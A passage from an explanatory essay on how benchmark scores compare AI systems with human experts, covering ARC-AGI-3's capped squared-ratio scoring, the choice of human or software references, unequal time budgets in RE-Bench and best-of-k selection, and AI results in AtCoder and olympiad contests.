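A medal also doesn't mean that the agent beat the best human, since bronze is enough and several teams can win one. Winning a medal in every competition would still be remarkable, because according to *MLE-bench*, only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The percentage is therefore a demanding measure of how widely an agent can compete with good human teams, but it doesn't measure how far ahead of them the agent is on any one task.

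### Capped scores and ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks limit the credit for beating the reference. FrontierCS, for example, usually caps the score at 100. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a more complicated rule. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The raw score on each level is the number of actions the player needs to finish it, and thinking doesn't count as an action.

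To set the reference, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median, which is third place among four or five finishers. The score for a completed level is

the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs as many actions as the human scores 100 percent on a level, one that needs twice as many scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores 0. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, explains that a plain ratio would give half credit for twice the actions, which the benchmark's designers considered too generous. A level score of 25 percent means that the agent was half as efficient as the human, not a quarter as efficient.

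The formula in the technical paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132 percent. However, the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent, and *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that the official scorecards cap the ratio after squaring it. An agent therefore reaches the maximum once it needs about 7 percent fewer actions than the human. If the human took 100 actions, an agent that takes 93 and one that takes 20 both score 115 percent.

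The designers wanted to keep one odd level from dominating the result. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds an unintended shortcut that takes 2, the squared ratio is 100, which would outweigh every other level in the game.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent. Credit above 100 percent on one level can therefore make up for inefficiency on another, but not for an unfinished level. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores, capped at 100 percent.

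An agent can therefore score 100 percent without matching the human on every level. If it gets 115 percent on each of the first four levels, it needs only 70 percent on the fifth, since (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70) / 15 = 1. An agent scores 70 percent on a level when it takes about 20 percent more actions than the human. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a total of 100 percent as matching or beating the median human on every level, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

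An agent can also score below 100 percent while being far more efficient than the human baseline on most levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Without the cap, an agent that used 51.7 percent fewer actions on every level would have a squared ratio of about 4.3. Someone who saw only the 98.6 percent might think the model was slightly less efficient than people.

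*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of 183 levels in one run on the 25 public games. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66 percent of the completed levels and hit the cap on 62 percent, so on nearly every level where it was at least as efficient as the human, the score does not show by how much. Its average score was only 59.4 percent, largely because it left 40 levels unfinished.

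The human reference has changed too. Until April 2026, it was the second-best player on each level, and the cap was 100 percent. ARC Prize found that one lucky run could set the standard for a level. Efficiency beyond the cap also earned no credit, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100 percent. ARC Prize changed the reference to the median player and raised the cap to 115 percent. It says this added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI systems.

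Even a reference set by the median player is higher than the average tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. People who got stuck score 0 on the levels they didn't finish, while the reference for each level comes only from those who finished it.

Other benchmarks use the same squared ratio with a different reference. *Witness* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, uses the average number of actions in successful plays by team members who hadn't seen the rules, and also reports scores without a cap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses 70 percent of the step limit in a maze benchmark, a reference it calls "not a calibrated human baseline". A score of 80 percent would therefore mean something different on each benchmark, even though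 their formulas are nearly the same.

### Why designers normalise scores anyway

A normalised score still shows whether a result is better or worse than the reference. The linear, ratio and logarithmic formulas all give the courier system's 95 km a score above 1, and all would give a plan of 101 km a score below 1. The same is true of any formula that gives the reference 1 and always gives a better solution a higher score. The choice of formula therefore affects only how large a system's lead on a task appears. A cap at 100 is an exception, because a system that beats the reference then gets the same score as one that equals it.

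Normalisation also makes results readable for people who don't know the field. Few readers could judge a raw score for rainfall prediction, which is measured by the critical success index. But when Zhang and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-4o scored 47.5 on that task, readers can see that it got almost halfway from the baseline to the top human entry. A negative score means the agent did worse than the baseline. If the baseline and top human entry stay the same, researchers can also follow successive systems on one task without explaining the units each time.

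A common scale is also necessary for averaging results over tasks with different units, although the average then inherits all the choices described above.

A benchmark can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing its formula and the raw scores of the starting solution, the reference solution and the system. A reader who knows the three distances in this example, 120, 100 and 95 km, can calculate any of the scores, but can't work out the distances from a score. The courier firm's result gives a linear score of 1.25, but so would an old planner at 101 km, an expert at 100 km and a system at 99.75 km. In that case the system would save the firm 250 metres a day compared with the expert's plan.

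## Which experts does a score above the reference beat?

The courier system's 95 km beats one plan by one expert. "Better than experts" could mean any of several claims, and a single reference solution usually supports only the weakest of them.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the firm asks nine more route planners to work on the same parcels. Including the first expert's 100 km, the ten plans measure 93, 96, 97, 99, 100, 102, 104, 107, 111 and 118 km. The firm then learns that someone outside the company has produced a 92 km plan, and a mathematician proves that no valid plan can be shorter than 90 km.

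| The system is better than | Evidence needed | Is it true at 95 km? |
|---|---|---|
| one stored solution | valid scores for both solutions | Yes, the stored plan measures 100 km |
| a typical expert | results from a representative sample of experts | Yes, the median plan measures 101 km |
| the best expert tested | the best result in the sample | No, one planner reached 93 km |
| the best known result | a search for the record on this task | No, the record is 92 km |
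| anything experts could produce with more effort | a bound very close to the system's result | No, 92 km is possible |

If the firm had only the 100 km plan, it could make the first claim but would have to guess about the others, because a single plan doesn't show whether it is typical. The exception is a stored solution that is the record, since a system that beats the 92 km plan has beaten all ten planners.

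The last claim is very hard to prove. If the system later found a plan of 91 km, it would hold the record, but a planner with another year to work might find one of 90.5 km. The bound shows only that nobody could beat the system by more than 1 km. For the world travelling salesman problem, the bound is much closer to the record. Without a bound, the best evidence is that skilled people have worked on the task for a long time and their results have stopped improving.

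How strongly a result supports the claim that a system beats the typical expert depends on how many experts were sampled. If a share p of all experts would beat the system, the chance that it beats all n experts picked at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 1, the system has a 5 percent chance of winning even if 95 percent of experts are better, so one win rules out very little. If half of all experts were better, the system would beat five out of five only 3 percent of the time, so five wins are fairly good evidence that it beats the typical expert. Twenty wins out of twenty would still happen 5 percent of the time if 14 percent of experts were better, which is 140 people in a field of a thousand.

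The calculation assumes a random sample of experts. Developers more often test volunteers or people they already know, who may be better or worse than the field as a whole.

### Several human results on one task

The DO Challenge, a drug-discovery task, shows how much the choice of human result can matter. Deep Origin, which reports the results, gives the solver a million candidate poses, each a molecule in one position inside a protein's pocket. Every pose has a hidden score for how promising it is. The solver may look up the scores of 100,000 poses and must then name 3,000 poses. The result is the share of the true top 1,000 poses that the solver named. The solver can submit three times.

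A solver who looks up 100,000 poses at random will find about 100 of the top 1,000 and can submit those, so a score of about 10 percent takes no skill.

| Who | Time allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 competing teams | ten hours | 16.4% |
| First expert | ten hours | 33.6% |
| A team that carried on after the competition | extended | 37.2% |
| Second expert | no limit | 77.8% |

In 2025 the best timed result from Deep Thought, an AI system tested on the challenge, was 33.5 percent. That was twice the best team's score, level with the first expert's and less than half the second expert's. A press release could accurately have used any of these comparisons.

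Beating the best of the twenty teams was a much weaker result than it sounds. The best team finished only about six points above what random lookups would give, and the first expert doubled that team's score in the same ten hours. The organisers had selected the teams from more than 40 applicants for their experience in machine learning and software engineering, and the teams could use AI coding assistants. Both experts had a background in drug discovery as well as machine learning, which may explain part of the difference.

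The two expert scores come from different people, so they can't show how much of the gap between 33.6 and 77.8 percent was due to the extra time. One expert in each condition is also too few to estimate what a typical expert would score.

Deep Origin repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. Six runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored between 53.4 and 92.2 percent, and three of them beat the second expert. The top run therefore beat the best human result on record, and because the scale ends at 100, no expert could beat that run by more than 7.8 points. But the human record came from a few attempts at a task that was about a year old, so it isn't comparable to a record that many people have tried to break for decades. The benchmark and several solution strategies were also public before the new models came out, and Deep Origin cannot rule out that the models had learned from them.

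### Solutions by task authors and working developers

Most open-ended benchmarks have only one human solution per task, so how much it means to score above that solution depends on who wrote it and why.

The person who designed the task often writes the reference solution too. Task designers know the problem and the scorer well, but they may have many references to write and little reason to keep improving a solution once it works. The risk of a weak reference is smaller on FrontierCS's algorithmic problems, where the expert's solution had to be well ahead of the best model's.

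GSO, the benchmark of software speed-ups, takes its references from developers who optimised the code in their ordinary work. They may stop when the program is fast enough for its users, even if an expert could make it twice as fast in another week. A system that beats this code has outperformed a real improvement, but possibly not the best the developer could have done.

### Software defaults

A reference can also be the performance of standard software before anyone tries to improve it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reference for 250 tasks in which a model writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The model receives working code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and has to produce a faster version. The score is the new version's speed-up over the PyTorch code.

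Ouyang and colleagues supplied no expert kernels because they expected people to run the benchmark on many kinds of hardware. Many of the tasks had no human-written kernel. A speed-up of 2 therefore means the model's code is twice as fast as what a programmer gets by using unmodified PyTorch.

The amount of expert work behind PyTorch's speed varies by task. For a single operation such as multiplying two matrices, PyTorch calls highly optimised code from the chip's manufacturer, so a model that writes a faster kernel has beaten specialists. Merging several operations into one kernel can make them run faster, but ordinary PyTorch code doesn't do this. On tasks with several operations, a model can therefore beat the reference without beating anyone who tried to write a fast kernel.

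Experts can also take years to produce a fast version. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the Transformer, appeared five years after the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Adapting that kernel to NVIDIA's next generation of chips took another two years. During the first five years, a system could have written a kernel that beat the default by a wide margin but was still far slower than the one experts eventually produced.

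PyTorch also has more than one possible default: its ordinary mode and a compiler that tries to speed code up automatically. On single operations, OpenAI's o1 beat the ordinary mode on 10 percent of tasks and the compiled code on 28 percent, because the compiler adds a small delay that matters for short calculations. On complete networks, o1 beat the ordinary mode on 12 percent of tasks but the compiled code on only 4 percent.

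A single setting can matter even more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched on TF32 in *KernelBench-Verified*. This mode lets recent NVIDIA chips multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. It takes one line of code, and they argue that practitioners routinely use it. The change made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 percent of the problems. On tasks that combine several operations, it cut the average speed-up of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88. The model's average over all tasks also fell, from 1.43 to 0.88, although part of that drop came from stricter tests of correctness.

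Much of GPT-5.5's apparent lead therefore came from a slow setting in the reference. A kernel whose only change was to use TF32 internally would have looked like a large improvement. None of the seven models tested had an average speed-up above 1 over the faster PyTorch at any of the benchmark's three levels.

An average of 0.88 doesn't show that the models were worse than a human kernel writer either. GPT-5.5 still beat the faster PyTorch on 52 percent of single operations and 64.9 percent of combined ones. PyTorch is a product that many specialists built for general use, and nobody had asked an engineer to write these kernels, so we don't know how well one would have done.

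### Published research

A published result is usually a stronger reference than a software default, because specialists produced it and reviewers examined it. But researchers often write a paper to show that an idea works. Once their method beats the earlier ones in a fair comparison, they may have little reason to keep tuning it for a higher score. They may also have wanted the method to be simple, fast or easy to interpret.

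Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, turned 90 papers from Nature and its sister journals' publishing family into tasks of this kind. An agent receives the paper's data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and has four hours to do as well as it can. The benchmark reports the relative gap

g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

and reverses the sign if lower results are better. A task counts as matched if g is at least 0 and as surpassed if g is above 0.1. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8 percent of tasks and surpassed it on 17.8 percent. In numbers of tasks that is 43 and 16, so on 27 tasks the model equalled the paper or beat it by at most 10 percent.

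The stricter figure understates how often an agent does better than the paper, because it requires a 10 percent improvement. If a measure cannot exceed 1 and the published result is above 0.91, even a perfect solution would not meet that requirement. The looser figure overstates how often agents do meaningfully better, because it counts a lead of any size.

Wang and colleagues accepted only papers that claimed the best result at the time, so each reference was originally close to the best known result, at least by the paper's own account. But 28 of the 90 tasks come from papers published in 2022 and 2023. An agent that beats one of these papers has beaten one research group's published result, and other groups may have done better since.

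The benchmark also measures only part of what the researchers were trying to achieve. Many of the papers judge their methods on several measures, but the score uses only one main measure per test set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a large positive gap by optimising that measure directly and ignoring the method's other aims. If a paper describes a way to design molecules that bind strongly and are easy to make, an agent scored only on binding has an easier problem than the researchers had.

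A published result could also be too hard to beat, for example if it depends on details that the task leaves out. To check, Wang and colleagues gave two agents the papers and told them to reproduce the methods. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5 percent of the published result, or exceeded it, on 30 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Both succeeded on 16, so at least one succeeded on 35. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on the other 55 to the limited computing budget and the agents' abilities. That may well be right, but the reproductions confirm the published results on only 35 of the 90 tasks.

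*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), another benchmark built from papers, calls the researchers' own solution a "soft upper bound", though a better solution may exist. It uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025, removing each paper's new method and leaving the older methods as baselines for the agent to improve on. An agent built on GPT-5 made three runs on each task. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline, and that run also beat the paper's own method.

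The task in that run was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction, and the score used two versions of the same measure.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Paper's method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent did 27 percent better than the paper on the first version and 13 percent worse on the second, where it also scored below the baseline. Its normalised score of 1.07 is the average of the two ratios. The run therefore beat the paper's result on only one of the two things the task measured, so "surpassed the published solution" overstates the result.

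A ratio just under 1 can also make an agent seem closer to expert level than it is. On a task in which a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4 percent accuracy. The authors reached 88.0 percent, so the ratio was about 0.91. But the strongest baseline, which the agent had been given at the start, already reached 86.75 percent.

### Contest entrants

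Contests produce many human results on the same task, so they can support a claim about typical competitors. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition with more than 400 registrations, in which teams of up to four people worked on problems from particular industries. The researchers later calculated where AI systems working alone would have ranked among the participants. A system in the top half of that ranking did better than the typical participant.

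It is less clear whether the system did better than a typical expert. People who enter a contest may be students, or professionals competing in their spare time. But the participants could also use any AI tools they liked, and people working with AI are harder to beat than people working without it.

Other benchmarks keep only the top of the leaderboard. *ReX-MLE* (2025), which is based on medical-imaging competitions, compares each agent with the ten best human scores and converts its rank to a percentile:

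1 − (rank − 1) / number of human competitors

If an agent is compared with the top ten competitors, first place puts it at the 100th percentile and eleventh place at the 0th. An agent in sixth place is at the 50th percentile, even if it also beat everyone outside the top ten. An agent at the 0th percentile might have come eleventh in a large competition or last. A reader who takes these for ordinary percentiles will underestimate the agent, because they compare it only with the best people who entered.

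The winner's score alone supports a claim about the best entrant, but not about how strong the competition was. MLRC-Bench has this limitation because it sets the top human entry to 100. The winner gets 100 whether the leading research groups all entered the contest or ignored it, even though winning against them is a greater achievement.

### Records in games and mathematics

In Atari video games, world records can be far above an ordinary human baseline. Researchers used to report scores on a scale where 0 percent was the score of a player pressing buttons at random and 100 percent was the score of a professional games tester. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) put the world records for 58 games on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400 percent. Rainbow, a well-known system of the time, had a median of about 200 percent,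 which was above the tester's score but far below the median record.

Toromanoff and colleagues described the usual baseline as a beginner's score and argued that claims of superhuman play based on it were misleading. *GDI* (2021) and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) later made the same criticism and proposed scales based on the world records.

A record is the right reference for claiming that a system is better than every human player, but a poor one for judging whether it is better than most good players. A system that scores 200 percent on the old scale but well below the record has beaten one tester and lost to the best player in the world, and many skilled players could rank between those two. Finding out where the system ranks among them would require testing a sample of those players.

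In mathematics, the natural comparison is often the record, meaning the best known solution. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a scorer identifies the better versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

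Such an improvement is strong evidence because it beats every published solution and doesn't depend on a sample of experts. Matches are harder to interpret. If the best known solution is already optimal, no system could do more than match it, but on other problems there may be a better solution that neither AlphaEvolve nor the mathematicians found. The records also vary in strength, since some problems have attracted leading mathematicians for decades and others may have had only a few serious attempts.

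AlphaEvolve also depended on people, who had to describe each problem and specify how to score solutions before the search could begin. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. But Georgiev and colleagues report that the system often needed much less preparation than usual, so the amount of human work probably varied a great deal between problems. Where it was large, the result is best described as experts with AlphaEvolve beating earlier experts without it.

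### Describing a human baseline

Researchers who want to claim more than a win over one solution need a human baseline, and readers need to know how the researchers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test.

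Pay can also affect how hard a human score is to beat. The people behind one of SuperGLUE's human scores were paid low wages, which may have made that score easier to beat. An expert paid a flat fee may stop at the first plan that looks respectable, but a prize for the shortest plan would give the same expert a reason to keep looking for a shorter one.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to justify their human summary figure if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. In the courier example, the ten planners have a mean of 102.7 km, a median of 101 km and a best result of 93 km. The system's 95 km beats the mean and the median but not the best result, so a developer who reported only "the human score" could choose whether the system appeared to beat the planners. ARC Prize faced a similar choice of figure when it changed its reference from the second-best player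 to the median.

Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of comparison. This is reasonable for many open-ended tasks. For example, having twenty kernel engineers each spend a week on each of 250 problems would take about 100 person-years, at 50 working weeks a year.

### The case for a weak but fixed reference

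Much of this criticism concerns comparisons with people. A benchmark with a weak reference can still measure progress between AI systems, as long as the reference stays the same.

When a score is a ratio to a reference, changing the reference can change which models appear to beat humans, but not which model is better or by what factor. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds on a task, an older model's kernel takes 5 and a newer model's takes 4. With PyTorch as the reference, the models' speed-ups are 2 and 2.5. With an expert's 4.5-millisecond kernel as the reference, they are 0.9 and 1.125, so only the newer model scores above 1. The newer kernel is 1.25 times as fast as the older one in both cases.

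A win rate is less robust. Both kernels beat PyTorch, the weak reference, so the task no longer separates the two models, but only the newer kernel beats the expert. Ouyang and colleagues allowed for this with an adjustable threshold, p. They counted a kernel as a success if it was correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, started with p = 1, and suggested raising p as models improved. With p = 2.2, the comparison with PyTorch separates the two kernels again.

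The reference also has to stay fixed, which is difficult with software. When Ouyang and colleagues ran kernels written by DeepSeek R1 for tasks that combine several operations, 36 percent beat PyTorch on one NVIDIA chip and 47 percent on another. New versions of PyTorch or different settings can also shift results. Researchers who want to compare models over several years therefore have to record the chip, software version and settings, or keep the old kernels and time them again. Zhang and colleagues designed their stricter evaluation to work on existing kernels, without asking the models for new ones.

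## Did the system and the experts work under equal conditions?

In the courier example, the system's 95 km may be the best of twenty attempts, while the expert may have reached 100 km in one afternoon. She might have got below 95 km with another week, and the system might have stayed above 100 km with only one attempt. Who is ahead can therefore depend on how much time and how many attempts each is given. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured how large this effect is.

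### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning research tasks. Their solutions were scored on the linear scale from 0 for the starting solution to 1 for the reference solution. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks and their raw scores. "Loss" in the table measures how badly a language model predicts text.

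| Task | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model | Logarithm of the running time |
| Write a fast GPU kernel for a running total | Logarithm of the running time |
| Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Build a language model without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Predict the best size and training length for a model from much smaller experiments | Loss plus the error of the prediction |
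| Turn GPT-2, a small early model, into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share solved of 175 held-out problems |

Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24 percent of the attempts matched or exceeded the reference solution, which scores 1. An agent could therefore do better than most of these experts and still score below 1.

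In a study of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had a total of two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. A news report in 2024 could therefore have cited this study as evidence that either group was better at AI research, depending on which time budget it used.

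The fourfold lead may sound larger than it was, because an expert may have made little progress after two hours. If the experts had reached 0.05 and the agents 0.2, the agents would have scored four times as high but still been only a fifth of the way to the reference. The experts also had an eight-hour limit, so they could sensibly spend the first two hours reading the code and planning, whereas someone with only two hours would go for quick gains.

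### How attempts of eight hours filled a budget of 32

None of the experts' 71 attempts lasted 32 hours. For longer time budgets, Wijk and colleagues grouped separate attempts and counted only the best in each group, so 32 hours of expert work meant four eight-hour attempts. They could divide the agents' time differently, for example by using eight hours for one long run or sixteen half-hour runs.

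The experts' 32-hour score is therefore what a firm could expect if it hired four experts separately and used the best of their solutions. One expert with 32 hours would read the instructions only once and could build on earlier work, but might spend the whole time on an approach that three other experts would have avoided. The pooled score could therefore be higher or lower than what one expert would achieve in 32 hours.

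The 32-hour score also depends heavily on a few attempts. There were 71 attempts on seven tasks, or about ten per task, and the best of ten attempts is in 40 percent of all possible groups of four. One exceptional expert could therefore raise the score on a task considerably.

### Turning scores into passes

Kwa and colleagues, also at METR, later used RE-Bench to estimate *time horizons*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. They fitted a curve to each model's results:

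chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

The formula requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure, but RE-Bench gives continuous scores. So Kwa and colleagues averaged the scores of the human attempts on each task that lasted between seven and nine hours, and an agent's run passes if it reaches that average. They count every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, because the experts had a fixed limit and tried to score as high as they could within it. Each agent made about eight runs per task, and its success rate is the share that passed, so a single lucky run doesn't count as success on the task.

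An expert doesn't necessarily pass half the time under this definition. If five experts scored 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.6, the average would be 0.5 and only one of them would reach it. Like GSO's success rate, the pass rate doesn't show by how much a run passed or failed.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates for 36 models, calculated from the run logs that METR published. These are some of them:

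| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Claude 3.5 was among the models METR's Neev Parikh discussed when he presented the original results in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*. Its 9 percent is compatible with the agents' fourfold lead at two hours because the two figures come from different comparisons. For the two-hour figure, the researchers compared the best of several runs with experts who had barely started, whereas the 9 percent comes from comparing each run separately with the average of experts who had finished.

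By early 2026 a single run of Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did at least as well as the average expert attempt, so these thresholds can no longer separate the strongest models. But the experts' scores date from 2024. The experts could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores, and today's tools would probably raise them further. The pass rates also don't show whether experts would still outscore the model with 32 hours.

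### The best of several attempts

Suppose an agent's runs on one task score 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and follow a normal distribution. About 9 percent of its runs beat the reference solution's score of 1. If the researchers let it make k runs and report only the best, the result looks like this:

| Number of runs, k | Average best score | Chance that at least one run beats the reference |
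|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 32% |
| 8 | 1.03 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.13 | 78% |

The agent is no better at k = 8 than at k = 1, but its reported score rises from well below the expert's to slightly above it.

Taking the best of several runs helps most when an agent's scores vary widely from run to run. A second agent that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 is better than the first agent on a typical run, but its best of eight averages only 0.94, so a table of best-of-eight scores would rank it lower. The variation also has to be between runs on the same task. If an agent always scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, running it eight times on each doesn't improve its best scores.

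A best-of-k score is fair if the user, like the researchers, can make k runs, pay for them and tell which is best. The courier firm can do this by running twenty planners on past days' parcels, measuring the routes and keeping the planner that produces the shortest ones. The cost of all twenty attempts is then part of the system's price.

But suppose the task is to forecast next year's parcel numbers. With eight forecasts, the firm would not learn which is best until the year is over. If it had no way to tell them apart, whichever one it picked would score 0.6 on average, while the best-of-eight score, chosen using the hidden answers, would be 1.03. A best-of-k score also misleads if attempts have consequences, as when the firm tries out each plan on real customers, or if researchers compare the system's best of many attempts with an expert's single attempt. In that last case, they should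 either compare averages or give the expert's side k attempts too, as METR did.

Developers can select an answer without looking at the answer key. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post about the 2025 release, describes how Anthropic had the model write 256 answers to each question on two benchmarks and then chose one with a learned scoring model. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic first threw out repairs that failed the tests the model could see. A user with the same selection method could get the same results, but would have to generate 256 answers for every one used.

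A system's score also depends on how it uses its budget. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a small model scored 291 points on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. When the model could generate many different solutions, evaluate them and refine them, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. On FrontierCS, by contrast, Mang and colleagues found that more thinking time was not enough to close the gap between models and experts.

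### The AtCoder finals

A live contest removes some of these difficulties, since everyone gets the same problem and has to finish by the same time. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites twelve of the world's best competitors to Tokyo each year for its heuristic final, where they write programs for an optimisation problem. An OpenAI system also took part in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI sponsored both events.

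The 2025 problem was to guide robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Contestants could add walls beforehand and move robots singly or in groups. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI's model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists. It led for most of the contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5 percent.

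The time limit shaped Dębiak's solution. According to a Korean newspaper profile, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), he judged that ten hours were too few to design groups, routes and walls together. So he put the robots into one group, moved them along a fixed route, and had his program improve the placement of the walls. At the end, he individually moved any robots that had missed their destinations. A different time limit might have changed his approach or the result. Dębiak thought that one contest was too little for a firm conclusion, and he considered the AI's ability to try many changes at once one of its strengths.

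The 2026 final lasted two days. Contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different brightness levels. They could change parts at most 200 times, so they needed a layout that worked for many levels. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. According to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, one human contestant briefly overtook OpenAI's system on the second day, but the system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score.

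The ratio depends on how the organisers award points, so Dębiak's estimate of the margin is more useful. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, experts may still have an advantage when given more time, but they now need much longer to catch up than in RE-Bench, where they did so within eight hours. The tasks and people differ too much for an exact comparison, and his figure is a guess, but he had beaten the previous year's system under the same kind of rules.

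A day after the heuristic final, OpenAI's system also won the algorithm final, in which answers are right or wrong. It solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, as saying that the system used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, had no internet access, and included a small amount of software that let the model use more computing power during the contest.

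The last detail shows the limits of equal rules. A contest can give everyone seven hours, but a system may try many approaches in parallel, which a person can't do. The result is still a proper win in the sense that anyone who needed the best program by that evening should have chosen the AI, but it doesn't show which side used its resources more efficiently.

Ginsburg describes a system that worked on the 2026 informatics olympiad problems under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best student. A limit on submissions matters when contestants learn from each one, because a system could otherwise submit thousands of programs and use their scores to guide its search.

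Winning one contest also doesn't make a system the strongest competitor overall. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder contest, ahead of 804 people. But CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent's results over several contests were equivalent to only 66th place in the ratings of active users. In earlier contests it had finished between 8th and 53rd.

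### One winner among 2,000

People also benefit from best-of-k. The FrontierCS benchmark project put an open-ended optimisation problem into Calico, the official programming contest of the University of California, Berkeley. Contestants had to beat a frontier AI to score at all. More than 2,000 people took part, and only one submission beat the strongest AI agent.

The best human solution was therefore better than the agent's. But it was the best from over 2,000 contestants, and the agent beat more than 99.9 percent of them. Even if each contestant had only a one in 2,000 chance of beating the agent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would.

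The result also doesn't show that only one in 2,000 experts could beat the agent, since most entrants to a university contest are not experts in optimisation. A fairer test of typical skill would compare the agent's average with that of people who had worked seriously on the problem for the same length of time. The contest is better evidence about whether a large group of people could still produce something better than the agent could.

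### Money and computing power

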